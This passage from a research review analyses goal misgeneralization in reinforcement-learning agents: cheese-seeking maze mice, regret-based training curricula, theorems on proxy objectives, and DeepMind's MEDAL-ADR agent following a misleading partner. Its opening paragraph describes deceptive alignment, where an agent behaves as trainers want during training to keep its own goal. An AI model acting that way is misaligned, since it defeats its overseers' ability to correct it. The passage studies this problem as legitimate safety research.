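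Some authors also worry that an advanced agent could recognize that it is in training and behave as its trainers want in order to keep its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Distinguishing levels would not correct such an agent's goal, because it would get full reward in them without changing that goal. A maze-running mouse that goes to the corner even though it gets no reward there is not doing this, so experiments with such agents provide little evidence about deceptive alignment.

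Others hold, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI system is and how closely people supervise it. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. In a reinforcement-learning curriculum, the reward supplies the supervision. It can correct the agent in every distinguishing level the agent meets during training, but not after training ends.

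### When more skill does more harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that optimizing an incomplete objective can become arbitrarily harmful. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources rule out having unlimited amounts of everything. A robot receives a fixed objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it gradually changes the world until it has raised that objective as far as possible. The person is then sure to end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses, if two conditions hold:

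- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition about moving the world too far. As an attribute grows, each further increase helps the person less relative to the resources it uses. Taking a little from a neglected attribute to increase another may help at first, but eventually the loss outweighs the gain.

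Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and its objective includes only revenue and engagement. If it raises these two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility first climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. If the other two can't fall below 0, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and utility at about 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than if they hadn't used it.

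The theorem concerns how far a robot pursues a fixed objective, not how skilled the robot is, though a more skilled agent can presumably pursue its objective further. The robot's objective is also one that a person wrote down incompletely, whereas a proxy goal in the sense used here arises under a correct reward. An agent whose learned goal ignored things that people value could still cause the same problem if it met the other assumptions. The mouse does not, because the worst it can do is miss the cheese. In the model, the harm disappears if the robot leaves the attributes missing from its objective unchanged. The person can also get steady improvement by regularly updating the objective, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

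Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address competence directly. They compare a policy that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows it completely and maximizes a proxy reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly safe. A highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Under their conditions, a proxy reward is safe for such an agent only if it carries at least

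$$\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,\varepsilon)$$

bits of information about what the designer values. Here $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, $v$ is the level of performance below which the result counts as a catastrophe, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly what an agent achieves for the designer by maximizing a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. $D$ measures how different two biased coins with these probabilities of heads are. With $v=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, for example, the designer would have to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

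The bound depends on the strong assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this only for outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value. They also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy reward does better than the uninformed policy if the agent optimizes it only weakly, so some competence can help even with a wrong objective. They leave open what happens with agents whose parameters are fixed after training, such as the mice and CoinRun agents.

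Clumsy agents can still be unsafe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, which covers clumsiness as well as wrong goals. A robot that drops things can do damage whatever its goal, and more skill would reduce that damage.

The simple model can include accidents. Suppose that reaching the proxy target costs $c$ under the true goal, as before, and that failing to reach any target now costs $d$. The true return in distinguishing levels is then

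$$k\,\big(1-(1+c)\,g\big)-d\,(1-k),$$

and more skill lowers it only if $g$ is greater than $(1+d)/(1+c)$. With $c=1$, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if each failure costs 0.5. If a failure costs as much as reaching the wrong target, more skill never makes the outcome worse.

This still leaves out the levels where the wrong goal does no damage and skill is useful. If only a fraction $q$ of the levels the agent meets in use are distinguishing, $qg$ has to exceed the threshold. For example, an agent might have a proxy share of 0.9 and meet distinguishing levels a tenth of the time. Even if its failures are harmless, more skill then does harm on average only if the harm from reaching the wrong target is more than about ten times the benefit of reaching the right one. The premise about harm is therefore most plausible where wrong goals can lead to very large losses.

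### Which premises are empirical

Whether a wrong goal survives, what the curriculum improves, and whether the goal changes as skill grows are empirical questions. The answers may differ between agents, level generators and scoring rules. Researchers can investigate them by measuring skill and proxy share separately at several points in training, in both new and familiar levels.

The argument assumes that an agent can still use its skills to pursue a wrong goal. This is true by construction for a planner with separate world and reward models, because it plans with the same world model whatever the reward model favours. For other agents, it is an empirical question, as is whether the skills work in new situations at all.

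The premise about harm is only partly empirical. Evidence is needed to show whether a real situation meets the theorems' assumptions, but the theorems themselves are true given those assumptions, and how much worse one outcome is than another depends partly on what people value.

Soares's broader claim is harder to test because it concerns systems much more capable than those he had seen. He wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions from the predecessors of such systems would be weak evidence either way, and he conceded that most of the early evidence he expected had already appeared.

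## Whether the curriculum finds the levels that expose a wrong goal

A curriculum that selects levels by regret may pick mazes that could correct the mouse's goal, or mazes that only make it a better navigator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied which happens, with two theorems and training runs in three maze tasks. Their results are the most direct evidence so far on how failure-targeted curricula affect a wrong goal.

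### Regret from a wrong goal and regret from clumsiness

Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. The regret of any other policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ can then be split into two parts, with all returns counted under the true goal:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\underbrace{\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\tilde\pi;\theta)}_{\text{cost of the proxy goal}}+\underbrace{V(\tilde\pi;\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)}_{\text{cost of pursuing it imperfectly}}.$$

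In a non-distinguishing level, the proxy goal adds no regret by definition. All the regret comes from the mouse pursuing that goal imperfectly, so the mouse can remove it by getting better at reaching the corner.

If the cheese is far from the corner, a mouse that runs straight to the corner and stays there has a regret of nearly 1, all of it from the proxy goal. A mouse that is worse at reaching the corner sometimes finds the cheese by accident on the way. The part of its regret that comes from imperfect pursuit is then negative, so its total regret is lower than the first mouse's.

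As the earlier model showed, an accurate regret score favours distinguishing levels more as the agent's skill grows. The effect is strongest for a mouse that always heads for the corner. Suppose it gets there with probability $k$, and ignore discounting and the chance that it reaches the cheese by accident. Its regret is $1-k$ in an ordinary maze and 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Regret is therefore twice as high in the second maze as in the first at $k=0.5$, and 20 times as high at $k=0.95$.

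In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, slowness added little to regret. With their discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that took 40 steps to reach the cheese when 20 would have been enough added only about 0.02 to its regret. Episodes lasted at most 128 steps, so a mouse that reached the cheese had a regret of at most about 0.12, while one that missed reachable cheese had a regret of at least 0.88.

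Their curricula ranked levels by estimated regret to decide which ones to replay, so the order of the scores mattered more than the size of the gaps. But noise is less likely to change the order when the gaps are large. If a curriculum judges each maze by a single attempt, a mouse with $k=0.5$ fails in half of the ordinary mazes, and the curriculum scores those the same as the mazes with displaced cheese. A mouse with $k=0.95$ fails in only one ordinary maze in 20.

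### What the theorems guarantee

Both theorems concern an agent that trains mostly in non-distinguishing levels and then works mostly in distinguishing ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share after training. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ of true return. Real training never finds an exact optimum, so the theorems assume only that the trained policy is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for its training objective.

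The first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return, as domain randomization does. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training but still pursues the proxy goal perfectly afterwards, where its true return falls short of the best by more than $\beta C$. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that, like the corner-running mouse described earlier, pursues the proxy everywhere and loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training. With $\alpha=0.001$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.72 after training.

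The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Whether training does so depends partly on what the network learns most easily. In the cheese-and-dish task, the network received the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese, which biased the network towards the dish. When each had only one grid, every method, including domain randomization, was somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Extra grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly changed the results of the curricula.

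The second theorem is about minimax regret, the objective that regret-based curricula approximate. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, then its true return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in any mixture of levels, whatever $\alpha$ was. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including the distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in every possible mixture of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

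This guarantee has two demanding conditions. The adversary that selects levels must find the ones with the highest regret, and the levels the agent meets later must be among those the adversary could choose. If the adversary falls short of the maximum regret by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

The reward also has to express the true goal in the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such levels. If so, a curriculum that focused on those levels would train the agent more on the reward's mistakes.

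The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. If two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse can choose only once, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. A mouse could then ignore visible cheese half the time in every other maze and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. As Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, once the agent's regret is no higher than this minimum in any level, the adversary selects only levels where regret can't be reduced further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective like the one in that paper could remove the problem.

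The theorems allow the same $\varepsilon$ for both objectives, which makes the contrast between them look sharper than it would be in practice. Getting within 0.01 of the best average return is much easier than getting within 0.01 of the best return in every maze. A curriculum that runs for a realistic time may end with a worst-case regret close to 1, in which case the second theorem guarantees almost nothing. Experiments are needed to measure how low real curricula bring the worst-case regret.

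### The experiments in three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the task with cheese usually in the corner, the one with cheese usually on a dish, and the keys-and-chests task, all on a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. In keys-and-chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added runs at 0 and 1. They updated each agent on 200 million steps of experience, or 400 million for keys-and-chests, and then tested it on 256 distinguishing levels.

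They compared domain randomization with robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. In the main runs, ACCEL's edits changed walls and starting positions, and in one task the positions of keys and chests. These edits never moved the cheese or turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each curriculum ran with two versions of the regret score. The estimated version took the highest return the agent had achieved in a level and subtracted its latest average return there. The exact version used the highest possible return instead of the highest achieved. In the cheese tasks, a program calculated the highest possible return from the shortest path. For keys and chests, it compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting things for each level. Such calculations are feasible in small mazes but not in most real tasks, so the exact version shows what a curriculum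 could do with much better scores than are normally available.

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Results with the curricula |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All four versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Curricula succeeded at shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Exact regret helped, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

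ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in every task at every positive $\alpha$, including 0.00001. Replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the curricula. As the theory predicts, while the agent pursued the proxy, the curricula chose distinguishing levels more often than the random generator produced them, and this was usually enough to correct the agent's goal. The exception was keys and chests with estimated regret, where the curricula did not choose distinguishing levels more often.

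To test whether domain randomization only needed more time, the researchers extended its training in the dish task from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. At $\alpha=0.001$, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as we would expect from the first theorem if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, the extra training brought diminishing returns, and after 1,500 million steps the agent still did worse than agents trained with most of the curricula for 200 million.

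The curricula could also make use of distinguishing levels that covered only a narrow range of cases. In one experiment, when the generator moved the cheese out of the corner, it kept it within a small square around the corner, while the tests put the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the square. The curricula selected levels with slightly displaced cheese more often, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to find cheese outside the square.

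The averages still hide failures that appeared when the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze. Even policies from the stronger curricula had the blind spots described earlier. Each map of these blind spots came from one trained policy, so the maps can't show how common they were across runs. But a mouse that misses the cheese in even one reachable position has a worst-case regret of nearly 1, so it has not reached the minimax regret that the second theorem requires.

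### How few useful levels a curriculum needs

The settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues make it possible to calculate how rarely the agents met a distinguishing level. Each training cycle ran 256 levels for 128 steps each, or 32,768 steps. In replay, updates occur only on levels from the buffer, so 200 million steps of updates took about 6,100 replay cycles. For each of these, the method ran on average two further cycles that only tested fresh levels. It therefore sampled

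$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{32{,}768}\times 2\times 256\approx 3.1\text{ million}$$

fresh levels. At $\alpha=0.00001$, about 31 of them were distinguishing, and about 7% of distinguishing mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach. One turned up roughly every 195 replay cycles.

ACCEL tested only one batch of fresh levels for each replay, so it sampled about 1.6 million levels and found about 16 distinguishing ones. Domain randomization also sampled about 16 distinguishing levels, but it trained on each for only one cycle. In the keys-and-chests task, these counts double because training lasted twice as long.

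ACCEL with exact regret corrected the goal in the cheese tasks after the generator had supplied about 16 levels that expose a wrong goal. At $\alpha=0.01$, domain randomization supplied about 16,000 such levels in the corner task and still produced mice that ran to the corner.

These levels are harder to find among the rest than the ratio of 20 to 1 suggests. If a mouse with $k=0.95$ tries each of 100,000 fresh, solvable mazes once, and only one is distinguishing, it fails in that one and in about 5,000 of the others. With exact regret, all of these mazes get about the same high score at first. Replaying them from a buffer separates them. The mouse usually succeeds when it retries the ordinary mazes, so their scores fall, but it keeps failing in the distinguishing maze, where the cheese is displaced, and that maze's score stays high until the goal changes.

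The curriculum would be less selective early in training, when the mouse also fails in ordinary mazes. A distinguishing maze generated then would compete with thousands of others that the mouse cannot yet solve. This gives some support to the idea that the mouse may become skilled first and have its goal corrected later, but it also means that correction need not wait for the generator to supply many more distinguishing mazes.

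Another advantage of ACCEL is that it can make more useful mazes from one it has already found. When it edits the walls of a maze with displaced cheese, the cheese stays where it is, so the new maze is usually distinguishing as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the edits. In one variant, each sequence of 12 edits ended by redrawing the cheese position with the same bias as the original generator. At $\alpha=0.001$, this would put the cheese back in the corner in about 999 of every 1,000 edited copies of a useful maze. This variant was less robust than the standard one, even though it could occasionally turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. Another variant left the cheese in place in about 35% of its edit sequences, and its results were between those of the other two.

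### When no training level exposes the wrong goal

The worry that a curriculum makes agents better at pursuing a proxy goal applies most clearly at $\alpha=0$, where the agents misgeneralized. The generator then supplies no levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and ACCEL's standard edits cannot create any, so essentially all the remaining regret can be used only to improve the agents' skill.

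The result changed when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese anywhere, or to switch the numbers of keys and chests. It then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha=0$, with either regret score. ACCEL used regret to select these levels and needed no information about the proxy goal. But the researchers had to allow edits that separated the proxy from the true goal. A designer who didn't know which feature to vary might leave it out of the allowed edits, and the curriculum would then behave like ACCEL with its standard edits.

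The researchers' checks of skill and proxy return indicate that low returns came mainly from a wrong goal rather than incompetence. In both cheese tasks, all methods did well in ordinary levels at every $\alpha$. Agents in the keys-and-chests task also did well, except those that had trained only on distinguishing levels and had never seen levels with many chests and few keys. Agents that earned little under the true goal tended to earn more under the proxy. These results support the premises that a wrong goal can survive training and that an agent can still use its skills in new levels.

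To tell whether the curricula made this worse, we would need to compare proxy return between curricula and domain randomization at $\alpha=0$, where neither could correct the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot proxy return for all the methods, but in the text they describe only the general trend and give no figures for this comparison. The text therefore doesn't establish whether a mouse trained with a curriculum reached the corner more often than one trained with domain randomization.

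A large difference was unlikely in these mazes anyway. Domain randomization already produced agents that did well in ordinary levels, so $k$ was close to its ceiling and a curriculum could add little skill. Proxy return in the test mazes was also limited because the corner was often unreachable. The generator for distinguishing mazes put a wall on the corner square about a quarter of the time, and other walls sometimes cut the corner off, as they did in about 18% of ordinary corner mazes. Even an agent that always reached the corner when it could would have had a proxy return of only about $0.75\times0.82\approx0.6$. A more sensitive test would need harder mazes, in which domain randomization leaves agents less competent, and would have to exclude mazes where the corner is unreachable.

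### Selecting for low return

Selecting levels for low return instead of regret favours impossible levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner and keys-and-chests tasks by replacing the regret score in replay and in two versions of ACCEL. The resulting agents did badly in both distinguishing and ordinary levels.

In the corner task, for most values of $\alpha$, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes in the buffer, compared with 18% of the mazes from the generator for ordinary levels. The researchers think training failed mainly because the agents hardly ever received reward in the selected levels.

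They also proved a theoretical version of this result. If an agent maximizes its return in the worst possible level, and that level is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of zero. A mouse that finds cheese, a mouse that runs to the corner and a mouse that stands still therefore all meet the objective equally well. The experiments produced incompetent agents instead of skilled ones with a wrong goal, so they are evidence against this way of targeting failure, but they don't show a curriculum making agents better at pursuing a proxy goal.

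### When the score misses the wrong goal

A regret-based curriculum can do worse than no curriculum. In the keys-and-chests task, when ACCEL used estimated regret, its agents got a lower true return in distinguishing levels than agents trained with domain randomization. Replay had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to bias in the estimate. It relies on the agent's highest return so far in a level, and the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance in a level with 10 keys and only 3 chests. Suppose the agent could earn almost 3 by opening all 3 chests quickly, but it has never opened more than 1, and it opened 1 in its latest attempt. The exact score is then almost 2, but the estimate is zero. In a level with 10 chests, the agent comes across them more often, so the estimate is more accurate and the curriculum selects such levels more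 often. ACCEL then makes edited copies of the levels that rank highly on the biased score, which may explain why it did worse than replay.

This is the closest the experiments came to the feared outcome, because the curriculum concentrated on levels that did little to correct the goal. Since proxy return generally mirrored true return, ACCEL's agents probably carried more keys too. But the number of keys carried partly reflects skill, as explained earlier, so a higher count would not establish whether their goal was worse.

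In discussing broader impact, they cite the warning by Ngo and colleagues that more robust capabilities could make a wrong goal more harmful, but answer that more capable systems would also be better at finding or constructing the levels that expose it. The results with exact regret support this, since the more flexible curriculum was also more robust. With the biased estimate in the keys-and-chests task, however, the more flexible curriculum did more damage, so a more capable adversary helps only if its score still reflects how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal.

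The commonly used scores may not pick out levels that expose a wrong goal. Rutherford and colleagues found that MaxMC and positive value loss were poor guides to what their navigation agent could still learn, and that the agent could already solve most of the levels in the buffers of existing curricula. They suspected that the agent predicted its own returns badly because it could see only part of its surroundings. Better predictions might not be enough for an agent with a wrong goal, such as a mouse that expects reward at the corner. The CoinRun agent had a similar fault, since its critic predicted high reward near the end wall with or without the coin.

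Suppose the mouse predicts a return of 0.9 in every maze. When the cheese isn't in the corner, the mouse still runs there, gets nothing and does worse than it predicted, so positive value loss is close to zero. If the mouse has never found the displaced cheese, MaxMC scores the maze at $0-0.9=-0.9$, compared with $1-0.9=0.1$ for an ordinary maze it has solved. Both scores would rank the maze that exposes the wrong goal at or near the bottom.

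The estimate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used avoids part of this problem because it subtracts the return that the mouse actually got. Such a maze scores zero at first, but after the mouse reaches the cheese once by luck, the score rises to nearly 1 the next time the mouse misses it. A lucky success is fairly likely in a small maze with one piece of cheese, which may be why estimated regret worked much better there than with keys and chests.

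Rutherford and colleagues also tested a score close to exact regret, one minus the agent's success rate, and sampled only solvable levels. This performed as well as their own method, which selects levels by learnability, both on the levels where each agent did worst and on hand-designed levels. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the score performed poorly because it favoured impossible ones. As in the maze experiments, regret itself was a good guide for choosing levels, but the usual estimates of it were not.

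Work published in 2026 mostly tries to improve how regret is estimated. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. It proposes a new score, Maximised Negative Advantage, which outperformed the existing ones in the paper's experiments. An advantage is the amount by which an action turns out better than the agent predicted. If the new score rises when outcomes fall short of predictions, as its name suggests, it could pick out the mazes that positive value loss misses. The reported gains are in agent performance and in identifying hard levels, so the score's effect on a wrong goal is still unknown.

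Other researchers have moved from regret to learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents it as a viable alternative for driving, where regret scores are noisy because rewards mostly follow sparse events such as reaching a destination or colliding. The paper measures success as the fraction of controlled vehicles that reach their goals.

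Learnability doesn't expose the wrong goal if the mouse never finds the displaced cheese. But suppose the mouse stumbles on it with probability $a$, where $a$ is below one half. That maze's learnability is $a(1-a)$, compared with $k(1-k)$ for an ordinary maze. At $k=0.5$, the ordinary maze always scores higher. Once $k$ is above one half, the maze with displaced cheese scores higher whenever $a$ is greater than $1-k$. If $k=0.95$, the mouse needs to find the displaced cheese by accident in more than 5% of attempts. Greater skill can therefore help this score expose a wrong goal too, provided the agent doesn't become so efficient at reaching the proxy that it stops finding the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

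## An adaptively trained agent that followed a misleading partner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their mazes so that agents could learn a particular wrong goal. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind unintentionally produced an agent with a wrong goal while trying to train one that learns by watching others (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). They trained this agent, MEDAL-ADR, with automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of training levels when the agent succeeds, so the case is only indirect evidence about curricula that target failure.

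### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves through a simulated landscape with bumpy ground and obstacles that it has to walk around or jump over. It earns points by visiting several coloured spheres, usually five, in a random cyclic order. Either direction around the cycle counts as correct. The first sphere the agent enters always gives it a point. After that, it gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each incorrect sphere, and a mistake restarts the cycle from the sphere it has just entered.

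The agent cannot see the order. With $n$ spheres, a random guess is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, or 1 in 12 for five spheres. But the agent could work out the order by trial and error, because its network receives the latest reward as an input and has a memory that lasts the whole episode.

Watching someone who knows the order is easier. During training, the landscape often contained an expert, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, not for following the expert.

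### How the training worked

The first five letters of the agent's name stand for memory, expert, dropout and attention loss. With dropout, the expert disappeared and reappeared at random times during an episode, so the agent had to remember the order to keep scoring. The attention loss was an extra training task in which the network predicted the expert's position relative to the agent. This encouraged the network to keep track of the expert but did not reward the agent for going the same way.

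The last three letters stand for automatic domain randomization. Bhoopchand and colleagues adjusted the difficulty according to how much the agent benefited from the expert, not how well it performed. They called their measure cultural transmission:

$$CT=\frac{(F+H)/2-S}{E}.$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and $F$, $S$ and $H$ are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, none of it, and the first half. If an agent can only follow the expert, it scores about $E$, 0 and $E/2$ in these three cases, so its $CT$ is 0.75. An agent that follows the expert and then remembers the order has a $CT$ near 1. An agent that does equally well without the expert has a $CT$ near 0, however many points it earns.

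The curriculum controlled seven quantities: the size of the landscape, the densities of two kinds of obstacle, the height and spacing of the bumps, the expert's speed, and how often the expert appeared or disappeared. Each quantity's range widened when average $CT$ at the edge of the range rose above 0.85 and narrowed when it fell below 0.75. The agent spent about 100 hours learning to follow in small, simple landscapes before the ranges began to widen, and the whole run took more than 300 hours.

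### What each part contributed

To find out which parts were necessary, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained each resulting agent ten times from different random starting points. They tested the first four changes in the table on a version without the curriculum, in simple landscapes of a fixed size. They tested the other two in complex landscapes.

| Change to the training | Result |
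|---|---|
| No expert | Score of about zero; the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
| No memory | Score of about zero |
| No attention loss | Score of about zero; the agent treated the expert as background noise |
| No dropout | Faster learning at first, but the agent could not continue after the expert left |
| Same range of landscapes, sampled uniformly without a curriculum | About half the $CT$ of MEDAL-ADR |
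| Hardest landscapes from the start | The agent hardly learned |

The curriculum therefore made a large difference to skill in complex landscapes. The finished agent could also learn from recordings of a human player, although it had trained only with bots. With these recordings, it reached a $CT$ of 0.85 in flat, four-sphere landscapes that were larger than any it had trained in.

Another test checked whether the agent was copying its partner. Both directions around the cycle are equally good, so an agent that worked out the order itself would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle the agent made went in the direction the expert had shown.

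### The test with a misleading partner

Bhoopchand and colleagues also showed the agent incorrect demonstrations, to further check that it was getting its information from the bot. In one episode, the bot visited the spheres correctly for 900 time steps and then began to make mistakes, and the agent kept following it. In another, the bot demonstrated a wrong order and disappeared halfway through, and the agent kept repeating that order without it. They called this "objective misgeneralisation" and found it unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

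These were single episodes. Shah and colleagues, who learned of the case from one of the agent's developers, tested it more systematically. They paired the agent with an expert, with a bot that acted randomly, and with an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in landscapes with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner now stayed for the whole episode.

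With the expert, the agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try. With the anti-expert, it kept following its partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues plot the average scores but don't state them in the text. They note that an agent that stands still or acts randomly usually scores 0 or 1.

In flat landscapes of the same size with five spheres, an expert bot averaged 23.5 points. Each sphere has two correct neighbours in the cycle and two incorrect ones, so a partner can keep visiting all five spheres without making a correct move after the first visit. By a rough calculation, an agent that followed such a partner perfectly and made as many visits as the expert would score about −21.5. Obstacles would reduce the loss by slowing the agent down.

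The agent could have detected the problem early. The first sphere gives a point whatever the order, but the second brings a penalty, which the agent's network receives as an input. Shah and colleagues describe the ideal response as following the anti-expert to the second sphere, noticing the penalty, and then exploring to find the correct order.

The agent may have kept following its misleading partner because the expert in training was always right about the order. The agent lost points there only when it strayed from the expert's order, so the best response to a penalty was to follow more closely. An observation by Bhoopchand and colleagues fits this explanation. They found a unit in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. When the agent was alone, the unit responded less strongly if the agent lost a point for the visit, but this difference disappeared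 when the bot was present. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one unit in a few example episodes.

Most of MEDAL-ADR's loss below zero came from following the anti-expert, since the agent could have avoided a score far below zero by staying away from the spheres. Its limited ability explains only why it didn't score high. It could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start, so it would probably have earned little even if it had stopped following the anti-expert.

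### How the ability to learn from a partner caused the loss

In the cheese mazes, an agent with a wrong goal uses its navigation skills to reach the wrong place. MEDAL-ADR also used such skills, but its ability to learn from its partner's behaviour led it to the wrong spheres. The same ability had let it find the hidden order when its partner was an expert.

As in the earlier model with penalties, whether more skill helps depends on how often the agent applies it to the wrong target. A wrong visit lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so better copying improves the agent's average score only if fewer than half of its partners are anti-experts.

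MEDAL-ADR could still learn and remember the order when the researchers added up to 30% random noise to the expert's movements, although it had never experienced such noise in training. With 50% noise, it could still succeed by following the expert while the expert was there. But tolerating erratic movement does not help the agent recognize a partner that moves smoothly through the wrong order.

The agent thus used its partner's behaviour as evidence about the task without checking whether that evidence was reliable. Both research teams suggest training with more varied partners. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose noisy experts and experts with different objectives, and expect an agent trained with them to learn when to copy and when to explore for itself. Neither team tested this on MEDAL-ADR.

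### Whether the curriculum caused the failure

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained some agents without the curriculum to measure its effect on skill, but neither they nor Shah and colleagues report testing such an agent with a misleading partner. Both teams tested only MEDAL-ADR with incorrect demonstrations, so we cannot tell from the published results whether the curriculum caused it to follow a misleading partner.

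The agent would probably have learned to follow without the adaptive curriculum. The training partners always knew the correct order, and none of the seven quantities that the curriculum controlled could change this. So whenever a partner was visible, following it and visiting the spheres in the correct order required nearly the same behaviour. Sampling the same landscapes uniformly would not have separated the two goals either. MEDAL-ADR had also learned to follow before the curriculum began to widen the ranges.

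But the curriculum may have stopped the agent from losing this habit. In a separate run without the curriculum, in a small, flat landscape with four spheres, the agent first explored, then learned to follow the expert, then learned to remember the order, and finally became independent. Its $CT$ then fell towards 0 while its score continued to rise. It had learned to discover the order by experimenting, which is what an agent with a misleading partner needs to do. The original paper and the journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), both report that this behaviour appeared only in agents that had first learned from a partner.

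In a similar run where the curriculum gradually enlarged the landscape, the agent's $CT$ stayed above 0.7 and the agent never became independent. The researchers wanted this result because they were studying learning from others. They kept the task difficult enough that relying on the expert always brought more reward than working alone.

This comparison is the best evidence that the curriculum contributed to the failure, but it is indirect. The researchers describe it using individual representative runs. A random guess at the order succeeds a third of the time with four spheres, so experimenting is easier than in MEDAL-ADR's five-sphere task. Nobody tested the independent agent with an anti-expert. Its low $CT$ suggests that it no longer needed a partner, but it might still have followed a bad one.

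The effect on the agent's goal may have come from how the researchers measured progress, so another adaptive curriculum might not produce it. Their measure counted independence as a fall in $CT$, whereas adjusting difficulty by the agent's score alone would have counted it as success.

The evidence about skill is stronger. In complex landscapes, the curriculum roughly doubled $CT$ compared with uniform sampling, and $CT$ largely reflects how well an agent follows its partner and remembers the order. If both agents trusted their partners equally, the one trained with the curriculum would probably lose more points to an anti-expert because it was better at following. The curriculum would then have made the agent more competent at pursuing a proxy goal, but the assumption of equal trust is untested.

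The team saved copies of its agents at regular intervals during training. Pairing those copies with an anti-expert would have shown how their tendency to follow it changed as the landscapes became harder. Neither team reports such a test.

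## Whether a goal learned early survives later training

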